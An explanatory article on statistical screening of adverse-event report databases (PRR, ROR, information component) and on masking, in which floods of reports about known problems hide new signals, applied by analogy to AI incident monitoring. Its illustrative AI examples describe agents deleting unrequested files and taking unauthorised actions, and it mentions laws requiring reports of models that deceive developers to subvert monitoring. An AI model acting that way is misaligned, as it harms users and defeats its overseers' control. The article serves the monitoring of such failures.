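# Can frequent reports of known AI failures hide new kinds of misbehaviour?

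## How reports are screened for unexpected patterns

Drug regulators keep large databases of reports in which doctors, patients and manufacturers describe harms that a medicine may have caused. Nobody can read every report closely, so computers screen the databases for drugs and reactions that appear together more often than would be expected from the rest of the data. The screening has a documented fault called masking, in which many reports about one problem keep another from standing out. Collections of AI failure reports are growing in a similar way, and they too include many reports of familiar problems. Whether these can hide a new problem depends on how the screening works, which people in drug safety have worked out.

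### Reports without a denominator

Clinical trials don't catch every harmful reaction to a medicine before it reaches the market. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, point to trials' limited size, duration and scope, and to the greater variety of patients in ordinary care. A reaction that affects one user in twenty thousand will probably not appear in a trial of three thousand people. A trial can also miss a reaction that takes years to develop or that occurs only in combination with a second drug.

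Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after approval, mostly through spontaneous reporting, in which people who suspect that a drug has harmed someone send in a report and the regulator does not search for cases itself. In Europe, the reports go to EudraVigilance, a database run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database held over 31.2 million reports at the end of 2025, covering nearly 17.9 million cases. One case can produce an initial report and several follow-ups, so there are more reports than cases. The same distinction matters for AI, where an incident is one real-world event and a report is one record of it, naming a system and something unwanted that the system was involved in.

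*Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps that lead to a report: someone takes the drug and falls ill, someone recognises the illness and suspects the drug, someone takes the trouble to report it, and someone translates the description into a standard medical term. Only a fraction of events are reported, and that fraction varies with how severe the event is, how new the drug is and how much attention the press is paying. People who took the drug and felt fine are not recorded.

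So the database has no reliable figure for exposure, the amount of use a drug has had. Five hundred reports of liver injury might come from ten thousand users or from ten million. The FDA, the American drug regulator, warns readers of its public dashboard that they cannot use the reports to estimate how often an event occurs.

Analysts can screen reports without knowing how many people took each drug. They compare one drug's reports with the reports on all other drugs, a method called disproportionality analysis. If 3% of one drug's reports mention liver injury, and only 1% of the reports on all other drugs do, the difference needs explaining. According to EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), the method assumes that the other reports cover a diverse selection of products, most of which have no connection with the event.

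### The two-by-two table

For each drug-reaction pair, the analyst sorts every report in the database into one of four cells. For AI, the system (a model or product version) replaces the drug, and the failure mode (the kind of unwanted behaviour) replaces the reaction.

| | Names this reaction or failure mode | Names only others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug or system | a | b | a + b |
| All other drugs or systems | c | d | c + d |

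Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, introduced the simplest measure, using British data. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the reaction's share of this drug's reports by its share of everyone else's:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does nearly the same with odds in place of shares:

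$$\text{ROR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

The two measures are almost equal when the reaction makes up a small part of the reports in both rows. Both equal 1 when the drug and the reaction are unrelated in the reports.

The information component (IC) starts from an expected count, the number of reports of the pair that would appear if drug and reaction had nothing to do with each other. With N reports in the whole database,

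$$E = \frac{(a+b)(a+c)}{N}, \qquad \text{IC} = \log_2\frac{a}{E}$$

An IC of 0 means the pair has exactly as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many, and 2 means four times as many. The IC is slightly more conservative than the PRR because E includes the drug's own reports, whereas the PRR compares the drug only with other drugs.

In practice, analysts shrink the IC towards 0 because ratios based on very small counts are unstable. The drug study *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors* adds 0.5 to both a and E. Tan and colleagues show that such a correction reduces the ratio from 100 to about 2.9 for a pair with one report where 0.01 were expected.

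These measures correct for some kinds of uneven reporting. If users of one drug report everything twice as readily as other people do, a and b both double and the drug's share stays the same. But the measures can't correct for eagerness to report one particular drug with one particular reaction. Fusaroli and colleagues give the example of autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database. Up to 1998, VigiBase held one such report. The vaccine did not change, but for 1999, after a fraudulent publication, since retracted, had linked it to autism, they count 42 reports against 0.4 expected.

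### Thresholds and a worked example

An analyst still has to set a threshold for these measures. Evans and colleagues required at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four cells depart from what chance would produce, and a value near 4 corresponds to the customary 5% significance level. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists these criteria among the most common. Another set it lists also requires at least three reports, but beyond that only that the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval be above 1. For the IC, the lower limit has to be above 0.

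The rules can give different results. A drug with thousands of reports may pass the confidence-interval test with a PRR of 1.3, but the older rule would reject it.

Suppose a database holds 10,000 reports about AI systems. Four hundred of them concern one coding assistant, and 12 of those describe it deleting files that nobody asked it to delete. The other 9,600 reports concern other systems, and 96 of them describe the same failure. Those 96 are spread thinly over dozens of systems, so there is no masking.

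| | Unrequested deletion | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coding assistant | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other systems | 96 | 9,504 | 9,600 |
| Total | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

Unrequested deletion accounts for 12 of the assistant's 400 reports (3%) and 96 of the others' 9,600 (1%). The PRR is therefore 3.0, with a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 5.4, and chi-squared is about 12.6. The ROR is 3.06. The expected count is 400 × 108 / 10,000 = 4.32, which gives a plain IC of 1.47 and a shrunken IC of 1.37, with a lower limit of about 0.4. The pair passes all the tests above.

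If the assistant had drawn only 100 reports, three of them about deletion, the PRR would still have been 3. But the interval would have started at 0.97 and chi-squared would have been about 2.2, so the pair would have failed both tests. The same ratio is weaker evidence when it rests on three reports instead of twelve. The result also depends on the 96 as much as on the 12, since a larger share among the other systems would have lowered the ratio.

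No threshold is inherently correct. According to EMA's guideline, very low thresholds produce many false alarms, which take reviewers' time away from the real ones, while very high thresholds delay or prevent the discovery of a reaction. The guideline also states that the choice of threshold affects performance far more than the choice of ratio.

### What happens after a signal

A pair that passes the threshold is a signal, meaning that a person should review it. Cutroneo and colleagues call the number a "signal of disproportionate reporting" and keep "signal" for information that already suggests a possible cause. The distinction is useful because a high ratio does not prove a cause. In VigiBase, growth retardation is reported with the polio vaccine 36 times, against 11 expected. But children receive the vaccine at the age when doctors notice poor growth. When Fusaroli and colleagues compared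 only reports for children aged 28 days to two years, they found 34 against 31 expected, and the apparent link disappeared.

Human reviewers first check whether the reaction is already known. Cutroneo and colleagues ask, "New to whom?" A doctor may never have seen the reaction, a researcher may be the first to find it in a database, and a regulator may not have it in the official product information. In Europe, reviewers use the product information to decide. If the reaction is missing there, they read the case narratives, looking at the timing, the patient's history and the tests that doctors ran, and judge whether the cases are coherent. There is no agreed gold standard for that judgement.

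Most signals are set aside after review. Evans and colleagues tried the PRR on 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were already known reactions, 13% were probably caused by the illness being treated, and 17% needed further evaluation. In 2025, EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals, about two thirds of them from screening EudraVigilance and most of the rest from the scientific literature. They closed 74% and sent only 2.7% to the agency's safety committee. The committee assessed 60 signals in all, including those from national authorities, and 26 of them (43%) led to a change in the product information.

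An EMA study suggests that statistical screening is worth reviewers' time despite such figures. According to PharmTech's *EMA database aids safety monitoring*, screening could have found about 54% of the important safety problems in the study earlier than routine methods did. The ratios are poor evidence of whether a problem is real, but they help reviewers decide what to investigate, and a problem they don't flag may go unexamined for a long time.

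### Three streams of AI reports

AI has no single counterpart to EudraVigilance. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several channels, which fall into three streams.

The most visible collections of AI failure reports are public databases. The AI Incident Database collects events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents by scanning reputable news media. The AI Incident Database and a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, both take submissions from the public. Journalists do much of the reporting that doctors do for drug side effects, so an event usually has to be noticed and judged newsworthy before it enters the data.

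A second stream is the reports that companies must send to regulators. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires them to report "serious incidents", such as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It does not cover near misses. California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, goes further in one respect. Even if nobody is harmed, developers must report a model that deceives its own developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition.

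The third stream stays inside the companies. Automated classifiers check a model's inputs and outputs during use. Slower, more thorough classifiers then re-examine the interactions that the first ones flagged, and other monitors periodically search stored logs for failures that the fast checks could not catch. A flag that names a system and a category of misbehaviour counts as a report for the two-by-two table, but an unlabelled line in a log does not. The stream produces so many alerts that sorting them burdens staff. It also misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A great advantage over drug data is that a developer's logs can also cover sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the developer may know the exposure, which a drug regulator does not.

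Jailbreaks and hallucinations are two familiar kinds of AI failure. A jailbreak is a prompt, or series of prompts, that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should block. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact.

Novel behaviour, by contrast, is hard to define because it is unclear to whom it must be new. AI has no official product information to check a report against, and Sidhu and colleagues find no standard classification of incidents. A workable definition is that behaviour is novel if no category for it exists yet, or if the category exists but nobody has seen the behaviour in that particular system. For example, if an assistant starts deleting files and only other assistants have done so before, the behaviour is new in the second sense, and the table can reveal it. Behaviour without a category has no column in the table, so no ratio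 can be calculated for it.

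## How many reports of one problem can hide another

The coding assistant in the last example stood out because a fair proportion of its own reports mentioned file deletion, while few reports on other systems did. Either proportion can change even if the assistant keeps deleting files just as often. Suppose 1,000 new reports are added to that database of 10,000, and none is about the assistant deleting files. These numbers, like the other AI figures below, are made up for illustration.

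| The 1,000 new reports describe | Assistant's deletion reports | Expected count | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no new reports) | 12 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| another system deleting files | 12 | 40.3 | 0.29 |
| the same assistant hallucinating | 12 | 13.7 | 0.86 |
| another system hallucinating | 12 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

Masking can occur when another system starts deleting files, because deletion then becomes common in the comparison group and the assistant's 3% no longer looks high. It can also occur when the assistant receives many hallucination reports, because deletion then makes up only a small share of its own reports. Fusaroli and colleagues describe the same mechanism for drugs. A lawsuit, a regulator's action or publicity brings in very many reports of one drug with one reaction, and these can raise the expected count for other pairs with the same drug or the same reaction. A surge of reports about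 a different system and a different failure mode lowers the expected count and raises the ratio a little, which Fusaroli and colleagues call background dilution.

### When another system dominates the failure mode

Suppose an analyst is screening system A in a database of 100,000 reports. The failure mode is unauthorised action, meaning that an AI agent did something it had no permission to do. System B is notorious for this failure, with hundreds of reports of it.

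| | Unauthorised action | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | $n_{11}$ = 12 | $n_{1\cdot}$ = 2,000 | 0.60% |
| System B | $n_{21}$ = 300 | $n_{2\cdot}$ = 5,000 | 6.00% |
| All other systems | $n_{31}$ = 88 | $n_{3\cdot}$ = 93,000 | 0.095% |

The first subscript gives the row. The second is 1 for reports of the failure mode and a dot for all the reports in that row. A's comparison group is everything except A, so it includes B:

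$$\text{PRR} = \frac{n_{11}/n_{1\cdot}}{(n_{21}+n_{31})/(n_{2\cdot}+n_{3\cdot})} = \frac{12/2{,}000}{388/98{,}000} = 1.52$$

The 95% interval starts at about 0.85 and chi-squared is about 1.6, so the pair fails all the usual tests and nobody looks at it. But A's share of such reports is more than six times that of the ordinary systems in the bottom row. With B out of the comparison group,

$$\text{PRR without B} = \frac{n_{11}/n_{1\cdot}}{n_{31}/n_{3\cdot}} = \frac{12/2{,}000}{88/93{,}000} = 6.34$$

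and the interval starts at about 3.5.

The masking ratio (MR), which Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *A Conceptual Approach to the Masking Effect of Measures of Disproportionality*, developed to measure this effect, is the second figure divided by the first. A's own share appears in both and cancels:

$$\text{MR} = \frac{(n_{21}+n_{31})/(n_{2\cdot}+n_{3\cdot})}{n_{31}/n_{3\cdot}} = \frac{1+n_{21}/n_{31}}{1+n_{2\cdot}/n_{3\cdot}}$$

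The numerator of the last fraction is the factor by which B multiplies the comparison group's reports of unauthorised action, here 1 + 300/88 = 4.41. The denominator is the factor by which B enlarges the whole comparison group, here 1 + 5,000/93,000 = 1.05. Dividing them gives a masking ratio of 4.18, which is also 6.34 divided by 1.52.

A ratio above 1 means that B is masking A. This happens only when the failure mode makes up a larger share of B's reports than of the other systems' reports in the comparison group. The number of reports on B doesn't matter by itself. Suppose B had 50,000 reports instead of 5,000, and 47 of them concerned unauthorised action, the same rate as among the ordinary systems. B would then account for more than a third of the database, but the masking ratio would be 1.00. In the table, B has only 5% of the comparison group's reports but 77% of the group's reports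 of unauthorised action.

The ratio of 1.52 is a good measure of how A compares with the average report, since B is part of the comparison group and is worse than A. But people already know about B. A reviewer looking for new problems wants to know whether A differs from systems that have no such problem, and the comparison with the 93,000 is more useful for that.

Masking also raises the number of reports that a new problem needs before it gives a signal. Pariente, Didailler and colleagues (2010), in *A potential competition bias in the detection of safety signals*, calculated this effect using French drug reports from 2005 and 2006. For a hypothetical new drug with 50 reports, nine would have to mention bleeding for the PRR to flag it. That number fell to four when they removed the reports on drugs already known to be associated with bleeding. For stroke it fell from five to three. For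 the other five reactions, including headache and hepatitis, removing the reports on known causes changed the number slightly or not at all. In the AI example, A has 12 reports, but it would need 16 to pass Evans and colleagues' rule with B present and six with B removed.

Masking can make a difference even when the masking ratio is well below 4. *An Experimental Investigation of Masking* (Wang, Hochberg and colleagues, 2010) gives a made-up example in which 500 of a drug's 20,500 reports involve some event, compared with 13,000 of the 1,053,000 reports in the comparison group. The drug's ratio is 1.98, just under a threshold of 2. A second drug supplies 2,500 of the 13,000 reports, about a fifth, and removing it raises the ratio to 2.39. The masking ratio is only 1.21, but that is enough to move the pair across the threshold. If the pair's ratio had been 1.2 instead of 1.98, the same masking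 ratio would have left it below the threshold.

### Why rare failure modes are most exposed

The formula is easier to read when it contains shares instead of counts. Let s be B's share of the comparison group's reports of the failure mode, and w its share of all the comparison group's reports. Then

$$\text{MR} = \frac{1-w}{1-s}$$

In the example this is (1 − 0.051)/(1 − 0.773), which is again 4.18. When B is a small part of the database, w is close to 0 and the masking ratio is roughly 1/(1 − s), so it depends on the share of the failure mode's reports that remain after B's are removed. The ratio is 1.1 when s is 10%, 2 at 50%, 3.3 at 70%, 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%. Raising s by five percentage points removes a tenth of the remaining reports if s starts at 50%, and half of them if it starts at 90%.

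Maignen, Hauben and Dogné (2017), in *A mathematical framework to quantify the masking effect*, find that masking grows slowly while B's share of reports is between about 10% and 70%, a range they call a "buffering zone", and rises dramatically above that. (They count B's share of all reports of the event, including A's, but including A's makes little difference when A has few.) The 70% figure is a useful rule of thumb, but masking doesn't jump at that point. A 50% share already halves the ratio, so a pair with a true PRR of 3.9 would come out at 1.95 and miss the older threshold.

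Many analysts look at the lower end of the 95% interval rather than at the ratio itself, and Maignen and his co-authors extended the masking ratio to that figure. The extended version, MRCI, is the lower limit without B divided by the lower limit with B. Its relation to the ordinary masking ratio is

$$\ln(\text{MRCI}) = \ln(\text{MR}) + 1.96\,(se - se')$$

where se is the standard error of the logarithm of the PRR with B in the data, and se′ is the same quantity without B. The standard error measures how uncertain the ratio is:

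$$se = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{11}} - \frac{1}{n_{1\cdot}} + \frac{1}{n_{21}+n_{31}} - \frac{1}{n_{2\cdot}+n_{3\cdot}}}$$

Removing B takes reports of the failure mode out of the comparison group, so the third term grows and the estimate becomes less certain. When B is masking A, the lower limit therefore rises by a smaller factor than the ratio does. In the AI example, the lower limit rises by a factor of 4.07 and the ratio by 4.18. The difference is slight because 88 reports remain, but it can be large when counts are small. The 2017 paper gives figures for a drug with three reports of an event among its 100 reports, when the masking drug has very few reports compared with the rest of the database. Each cell shows the masking ratio for the PRR, then the one for its lower limit.

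| All reports of the event | B has 10% of them | 50% | 75% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.13 / 1.12 | 2.42 / 2.14 | 8.46 / 4.82 | 16.92 / 6.01 |
| 50 | 1.11 / 1.11 | 2.13 / 2.05 | 4.68 / 4.14 | 6.68 / 5.55 |
| 100 | 1.11 / 1.11 | 2.05 / 2.01 | 4.39 / 4.15 | 5.68 / 5.25 |

The steep rise after 70% appears in every row, and it is steepest where the event is rarest. With 20 reports, 80% of them from B, B has 16, A has three, and all other drugs together have one. The masking ratio of 16.92 depends on that single report. One more report from another drug would lower the ratio to about 9.

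One drug or system can also dominate the reports of a rare event more easily. If a failure mode has 100 reports in all, 70 of them make up 70%, and a single widely shared news story might produce that many. For a failure mode with 10,000 reports, it would take 7,000. Maignen and his co-authors found in two real databases that masking mostly affected events with fewer than 100 reports. A quick estimate from B's share alone is least reliable for these events, and the authors recommend calculating the exact figure for them.

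In about two million simulated tables, the drug that most suppressed the PRR also most suppressed its lower limit. Unmasking added 77,036 signals under the PRR test and 68,900 under the lower-limit test, but only 42,054 of these appeared under both. The overlap was greater where the masking was strong. The simulation included extreme cases that real databases are unlikely to contain, so its totals don't show how common masking is in practice.

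### When another failure mode dominates the same system

Suppose A itself draws many reports of hallucination, while the analyst is looking for unauthorised action. In the two-by-two table, A has a + b reports, of which a describe unauthorised action, and the other systems have c + d reports, of which c do. Let f₁ be hallucination's share of A's reports, and f₀ its share of the other systems' reports.

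Assume for now that no report names both failure modes. Taking out the hallucination reports then leaves a and c as they were. A's total shrinks to (a + b)(1 − f₁) and the others' total to (c + d)(1 − f₀), so the new ratio is

$$\text{PRR}' = \frac{a\,/\,[(a+b)(1-f_1)]}{c\,/\,[(c+d)(1-f_0)]} = \text{PRR}\times\frac{1-f_0}{1-f_1}$$

The last fraction is the masking ratio for this direction. It has the same form as the earlier ratio and also equals 1 when the two shares are equal.

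Suppose 12 of the 20,000 reports about A describe unauthorised action, as do 40 of the 80,000 reports about the others. The PRR is then 1.2. The effect of removing hallucination reports depends on how they were divided between A and the others.

| Hallucination's share of reports | A, after removal | Others, after removal | PRR before | PRR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of A's, 10% of the others' | 12 in 2,000 | 40 in 72,000 | 1.2 | 10.8 |
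| 90% of A's, 90% of the others' | 12 in 2,000 | 40 in 8,000 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With hallucination concentrated in A, the factor is 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the PRR goes from 1.2 to 10.8. With hallucination at 90% everywhere, the factor is 0.1/0.1 = 1 and the PRR does not change, even though there are far more hallucination reports (90,000 out of 100,000, against 26,000). So a database can consist mostly of hallucination reports without their masking anything in the PRR. Masking depends on whether hallucination makes up a much larger share of the reports for some systems than for others.

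Statistical uncertainty matters less in this direction. Removing the hallucination reports leaves all 52 reports of unauthorised action in place, so the standard error hardly changes and the lower limit also rises about ninefold, from 0.63 to 5.7.

The reports alone can't establish whether 1.2 or 10.8 is more accurate, because disproportionality analysis uses a system's total reports as a rough stand-in for how much people use it. If A handles a fifth of all sessions, then 12 of the 52 reports is close to what its use alone would predict, and 1.2 is about right. If A is lightly used but its users report every hallucination, the 20,000 reports exaggerate its use, and 10.8 may be more accurate.

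There is a close parallel in drug safety data. Companies must report any event they cannot rule out as a side effect, and their patient support programmes produce many of these reports. Klein, Scholl and colleagues (2018), in *When More Is Less*, call such reports precautionary when nothing in the case description links the event to the drug. For one product, an erythropoietin, they classed 2,757 of the 3,112 reports in the Dutch database (89%) as precautionary. Screening with all the reports gave 54 signals for this drug. When they removed the precautionary reports, 16 new signals appeared, and they judged that 10 of those needed further evaluation.

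But 27 of the original 54 signals vanished, which the formula above can't explain, since it never lowers the ratio when the removed reports are concentrated in A. The reason is overlap. The precautionary reports named reactions too, so removing them took away part of a as well as part of the total. Let g₁ be the share of A's reports of the rarer failure mode that also belong to the flood, and g₀ the same share for all other systems. The full version is

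$$\text{PRR}' = \text{PRR}\times\frac{1-g_1}{1-g_0}\times\frac{1-f_0}{1-f_1}$$

Removing 89% of the erythropoietin's reports multiplies the ratio by about 8.8 for a reaction that no precautionary report mentioned, if the other drugs' reports stay as they were. Klein and colleagues found that 99% of the drug's reports of death were precautionary, so the same removal cuts the ratio for death to about a tenth of what it was.

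AI failures can overlap like this. An agent that invents a file path and then deletes whatever it finds there has both hallucinated and acted without permission, and a careful reporter would name both. If six of A's 12 reports of unauthorised action also mentioned hallucination and none of the others' 40 did, removing the hallucination reports would lower A's PRR from 10.8 to 5.4. If all 12 mentioned it, A would have no reports of unauthorised action left.

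### Floods that raise other ratios

Background dilution occurs when the masking ratio is below 1. If B were instead a system with 50,000 reports, none of them about unauthorised action, the formula's numerator would be 1 and its denominator would be 1 + 50,000/93,000, so the masking ratio would be 0.65. A's PRR would be 9.75 with this system in the comparison group and 6.34 without it.

That does no harm for A, since the pair gives a signal either way, but it can produce false alarms in other cases. If A had 27 reports of unauthorised action among 20,000, its PRR would be 1.43 without the flood, which fails all the usual tests, and 2.19 with the flood, which passes them.

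A large number of reports about one product can mask some signals for other products and inflate other signals. By July 2022, COVID-19 vaccines accounted for more than 10% of the cases in VigiBase. Adjaï, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the vaccination against SARS-CoV-2 campaign on disproportionality indicator*, recalculated the information component for 21 reactions without the vaccine reports. Most of the reactions known to be related to the vaccines gained potential signals for other products, while most of the unrelated reactions lost some. Dodd, Păcurariu and colleagues (2018), in *Masking by vaccines in pediatric drug safety signal detection*, found much the same in children's reports in EudraVigilance. Removing the vaccine reports generally lowered the reporting odds ratio, both for genuine side effects and for drug-event pairs with no real connection, but raised it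 for events that people often report after vaccination.

We should expect this from the formula, since B has a different share of each failure mode's reports and therefore a different masking ratio for each. It also fits *Outlier removal to uncover patterns in adverse drug reaction surveillance* (2013), which describes masking as "a local phenomenon". Masking has to be assessed for particular pairs, not for a database as a whole.

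In their 2014 paper, Maignen and colleagues report that the drug with the most reports of an event masks it most strongly, leaving aside the drug under study. This gives a quick way to find the likely source of masking when each drug is a small part of a large database, but it can fail when one product is very widely reported. Suppose a chatbot accounts for 60% of the comparison group's reports and 50% of that group's reports of unauthorised action. It would top the list for that failure mode, but its masking ratio would be 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The chatbot lowers the background rate of unauthorised action, so removing it would lower A's ratio.

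### Reports that name two systems

So far, each report has appeared in only one row. Real drug reports often name several drugs, and an AI report might name both a coding product and the other company's model it runs on. If a report that names both A and B counts once for each, it appears in two rows, and removing B may or may not remove the report from A's row.

In the 2017 paper, Maignen and colleagues avoid this by putting every report that names A, the system being screened, in A's row, whatever else it names. B's row holds reports that name B but not A, and the last row holds reports that name neither. When the analyst screens B instead, reports that name both move to B's row.

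The rule has a large effect when there are many shared reports. Suppose six of A's 12 reports of unauthorised action also name B. The rule keeps them with A, so removing B's row still gives a PRR of 6.34. If an analyst instead deleted every report that mentioned B, A would have six such reports among 1,994, and a PRR of 3.2. Keeping the shared reports risks blaming A for something B did, but deleting them may discard half the evidence about A.

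Fusaroli and colleagues looked at the antidepressant venlafaxine and rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. Statins, the common cholesterol drugs, are a known cause and appear in 43% of VigiBase's rhabdomyolysis reports. Removing the reports of statins with rhabdomyolysis cut the expected number of rhabdomyolysis reports for venlafaxine from 71 to 36. The observed number fell only from 274 to 255, because just 19 of those reports also named a statin. As a result, the signal for venlafaxine became much stronger.

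## What masking has hidden in drug safety data

The formulas give the conditions for masking, but not how often it has hidden signals in a real database. To find out, researchers remove the reports they suspect are masking signals and count the new signals that appear. Searches across many reactions have found few new signals relative to the number already detected. Studies of single reactions have found masking strong enough to hide a signal for years.

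### Searches across whole databases

*An Experimental Investigation of Masking*, from 2010, was the first systematic search of a large regulator's database. Using reports that the FDA received from 2001 through 2005, the team screened every drug for each of 63 selected reactions and found 8,719 signals before any removals.

The team then set rules for choosing which drugs to remove. A drug had to appear with the reaction more often than expected, and its count had to be among the most statistically surprising. Some versions of the rules also considered closely related drugs. Depending on the rules, removing the drugs added 38 to 156 signals, an increase of 0.43% to 1.8%. It also eliminated a substantial number of the original signals, probably partly because many reports name several drugs.

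Extra signals are useful only if some of them are real. An earlier study had rated the strength of the outside evidence for each suspected reaction to 29 drugs. None of the new signals for these drugs had strong evidence behind it, though two had evidence of a possible causal link. Most of the others had no outside support or concerned reactions already on the drug's original label. This is discouraging, but it rests on few signals, and a reaction nobody has noticed yet would have no outside support either.

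On a limited part of the data, the team also tested every drug and drug group to see which removals uncovered the most signals. This found up to ten times as many new signals as the practical rules had, so those rules missed a good deal of masking. Some of the extra signals are probably due to chance, though, because trying every possible removal and keeping the best will push some pairs over the threshold even when there is no real effect.

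The authors concluded that routine unmasking of large databases was not justified, and that analysts should do it only when they already know of a problem or see an obvious imbalance in the data. This conclusion suits drug companies, which would otherwise have more signals to investigate. The American pharmaceutical trade association paid for part of the study, and two of the authors worked for Pfizer and owned its stock. But one of those two, Manfred Hauben, later co-wrote the work with François Maignen that is more favourable to unmasking.

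In *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* (2014), Maignen, Hauben and colleagues examined almost 50,000 drug-reaction pairs in EudraVigilance and Pfizer's database, choosing reactions that matter for public health. They used masking ratios to identify the products with the strongest masking effect, then removed those products from the data.

About 60% of the drug-reaction pairs in EudraVigilance had a masking ratio above 1, as did 84% in the Pfizer database. These percentages are high because even a ratio of 1.01 counts. Nearly every reaction has some drug with more than its share of the reports, and that drug slightly masks the others. Important masking affected only 0.003% of pairs, or one or two in every 50,000, mostly for reactions that people rarely report.

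Removing the strongest masking products still revealed 974 new signals in EudraVigilance, some of which were true. If important masking was that rare, almost all of these signals must have come from pairs that mild masking had kept just under the threshold. This fits with the ranking of pairs, which hardly changed. A reviewer who ignored the threshold and worked down the list from the highest ratio would have missed little.

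### Signals that appeared years late

One signal revealed by unmasking concerned fusafungine, an antibiotic spray for the nose and throat. Maignen and colleagues report in their 2017 paper that, five years after their analysis, the EU revoked the spray's marketing authorisations because of the same risk.

The masking ratio was only 1.04. If the threshold was 2, for example, the PRR must have been at least 1.92 before unmasking, and an analyst with a threshold of 1.9 would have seen the signal without removing any reports. The case is better evidence against treating a threshold as a sharp line than evidence that masking is strong. Unmasking also might not have saved the whole five years, since regulators would still have had to review the cases and might have learned of the risk by another route.

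Masking had a much larger effect on venlafaxine and rhabdomyolysis, the pair for which Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports. The FDA approved venlafaxine in 1993, but the pair became a signal in VigiBase only in 2010, seven years later than it would have without masking. In 2003, there were 15 reports against 23 expected, so venlafaxine seemed to be less of a problem than the average drug. Without the statin reports, there were 14 against 6 expected, which was already enough for a signal.

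Removing the statin reports cut the expected count to about a quarter in 2003, but only to about half in 2024. Statins must therefore have supplied roughly three quarters of all rhabdomyolysis reports in 2003, which is in the range where masking rises steeply. Fusaroli and colleagues suggest that the masking faded because people reported the expected reaction less over time, and because statins drew less attention after one of them, cerivastatin, left the market in 2001. Because of that withdrawal, an analyst in 2003 would have had good reason to suspect statins even without hindsight.

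### Covid-19 vaccines in EudraVigilance

Statins dominated the reports of one reaction, whereas Covid-19 vaccines led to a large number of reports about many reactions. In 2023, researchers rechecked 52 signals in EudraVigilance, covering 38 active substances, by calculating the reporting odds ratio (ROR) with and without the vaccine reports. EMA's safety committee had already discussed some of these signals, and others came from the database itself.

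Without the vaccine reports, the lower end of the 95% interval rose for 15 of the pairs, fell for 35 and stayed the same for two. Only six pairs crossed the threshold of 1.

| Drug and reaction | Lower limit with vaccine reports | Lower limit without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bleomycin, immune thrombocytopenia (low platelets) | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Vortioxetine, heavy menstrual bleeding | 0.30 | 1.06 |
| Caplacizumab, heavy menstrual bleeding | 0.98 | 3.47 |
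| Ziprasidone, amenorrhoea (absent periods) | 0.84 | 1.67 |
| Azacitidine, pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) | 0.81 | 2.01 |
| Adalimumab, immune reconstitution inflammatory syndrome | 1.14 | 0.94 |

The vaccine reports had masked the first five pairs and pushed the last one over the threshold. Four of those five concern menstrual problems or pericarditis, which people reported in large numbers after vaccination. Both pairs with heavy menstrual bleeding rose by a factor of about 3.5, although one involves an antidepressant and the other a treatment for a rare clotting disorder. This similarity follows from the formula, because the masking ratio hardly depends on the drug being screened.

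Five in 52 is not an estimate of how common masking is in EudraVigilance, because many of these pairs had already attracted attention. A signal that masking had completely hidden was unlikely to get into the sample.

### Osteonecrosis and its lawsuits

*Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured masking in detail for one reaction, osteonecrosis, which is the death of bone that has lost its blood supply. Glucocorticoids, anti-inflammatory steroids such as prednisone, are a well-known cause. The team counted 24,087 cases outside the jaw among 20.7 million FDA reports from 2004 to mid-2026.

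Much of that count came from two groups of drugs. Drugs that slow bone loss, such as the bisphosphonates, can cause osteonecrosis of the jaw, and many reports don't specify which bone was affected, so some jaw cases probably remained in the count. The other group was HIV drugs named in lawsuits. Lawyers filed 5,937 of the 7,027 osteonecrosis cases for one of these drugs, tenofovir disoproxil. Its ROR was 157.9 in all reports and 6.33 in reports from health professionals.

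To gauge this distortion, the team picked 34 negative controls, drugs with no plausible way of causing osteonecrosis, such as antihistamines and a thyroid hormone. Without distortion, their ratios should scatter around 1, but all 34 were below 1. The team then removed the dominant drugs in two steps.

| Reports removed | Median ROR of the 34 controls | Controls still below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 100% |
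| Bone-loss drugs and litigated HIV drugs (383,790 reports) | 0.38 | 94% |
| Glucocorticoids as well (571,815 reports in all) | 0.44 | 88% |

The first step removed 58% of the osteonecrosis cases (s) but less than 2% of all reports (w). The formula (1 − w)/(1 − s) then gives a masking ratio of 2.34. Qi and colleagues found that the remaining signals they followed rose by a median factor of 2.35.

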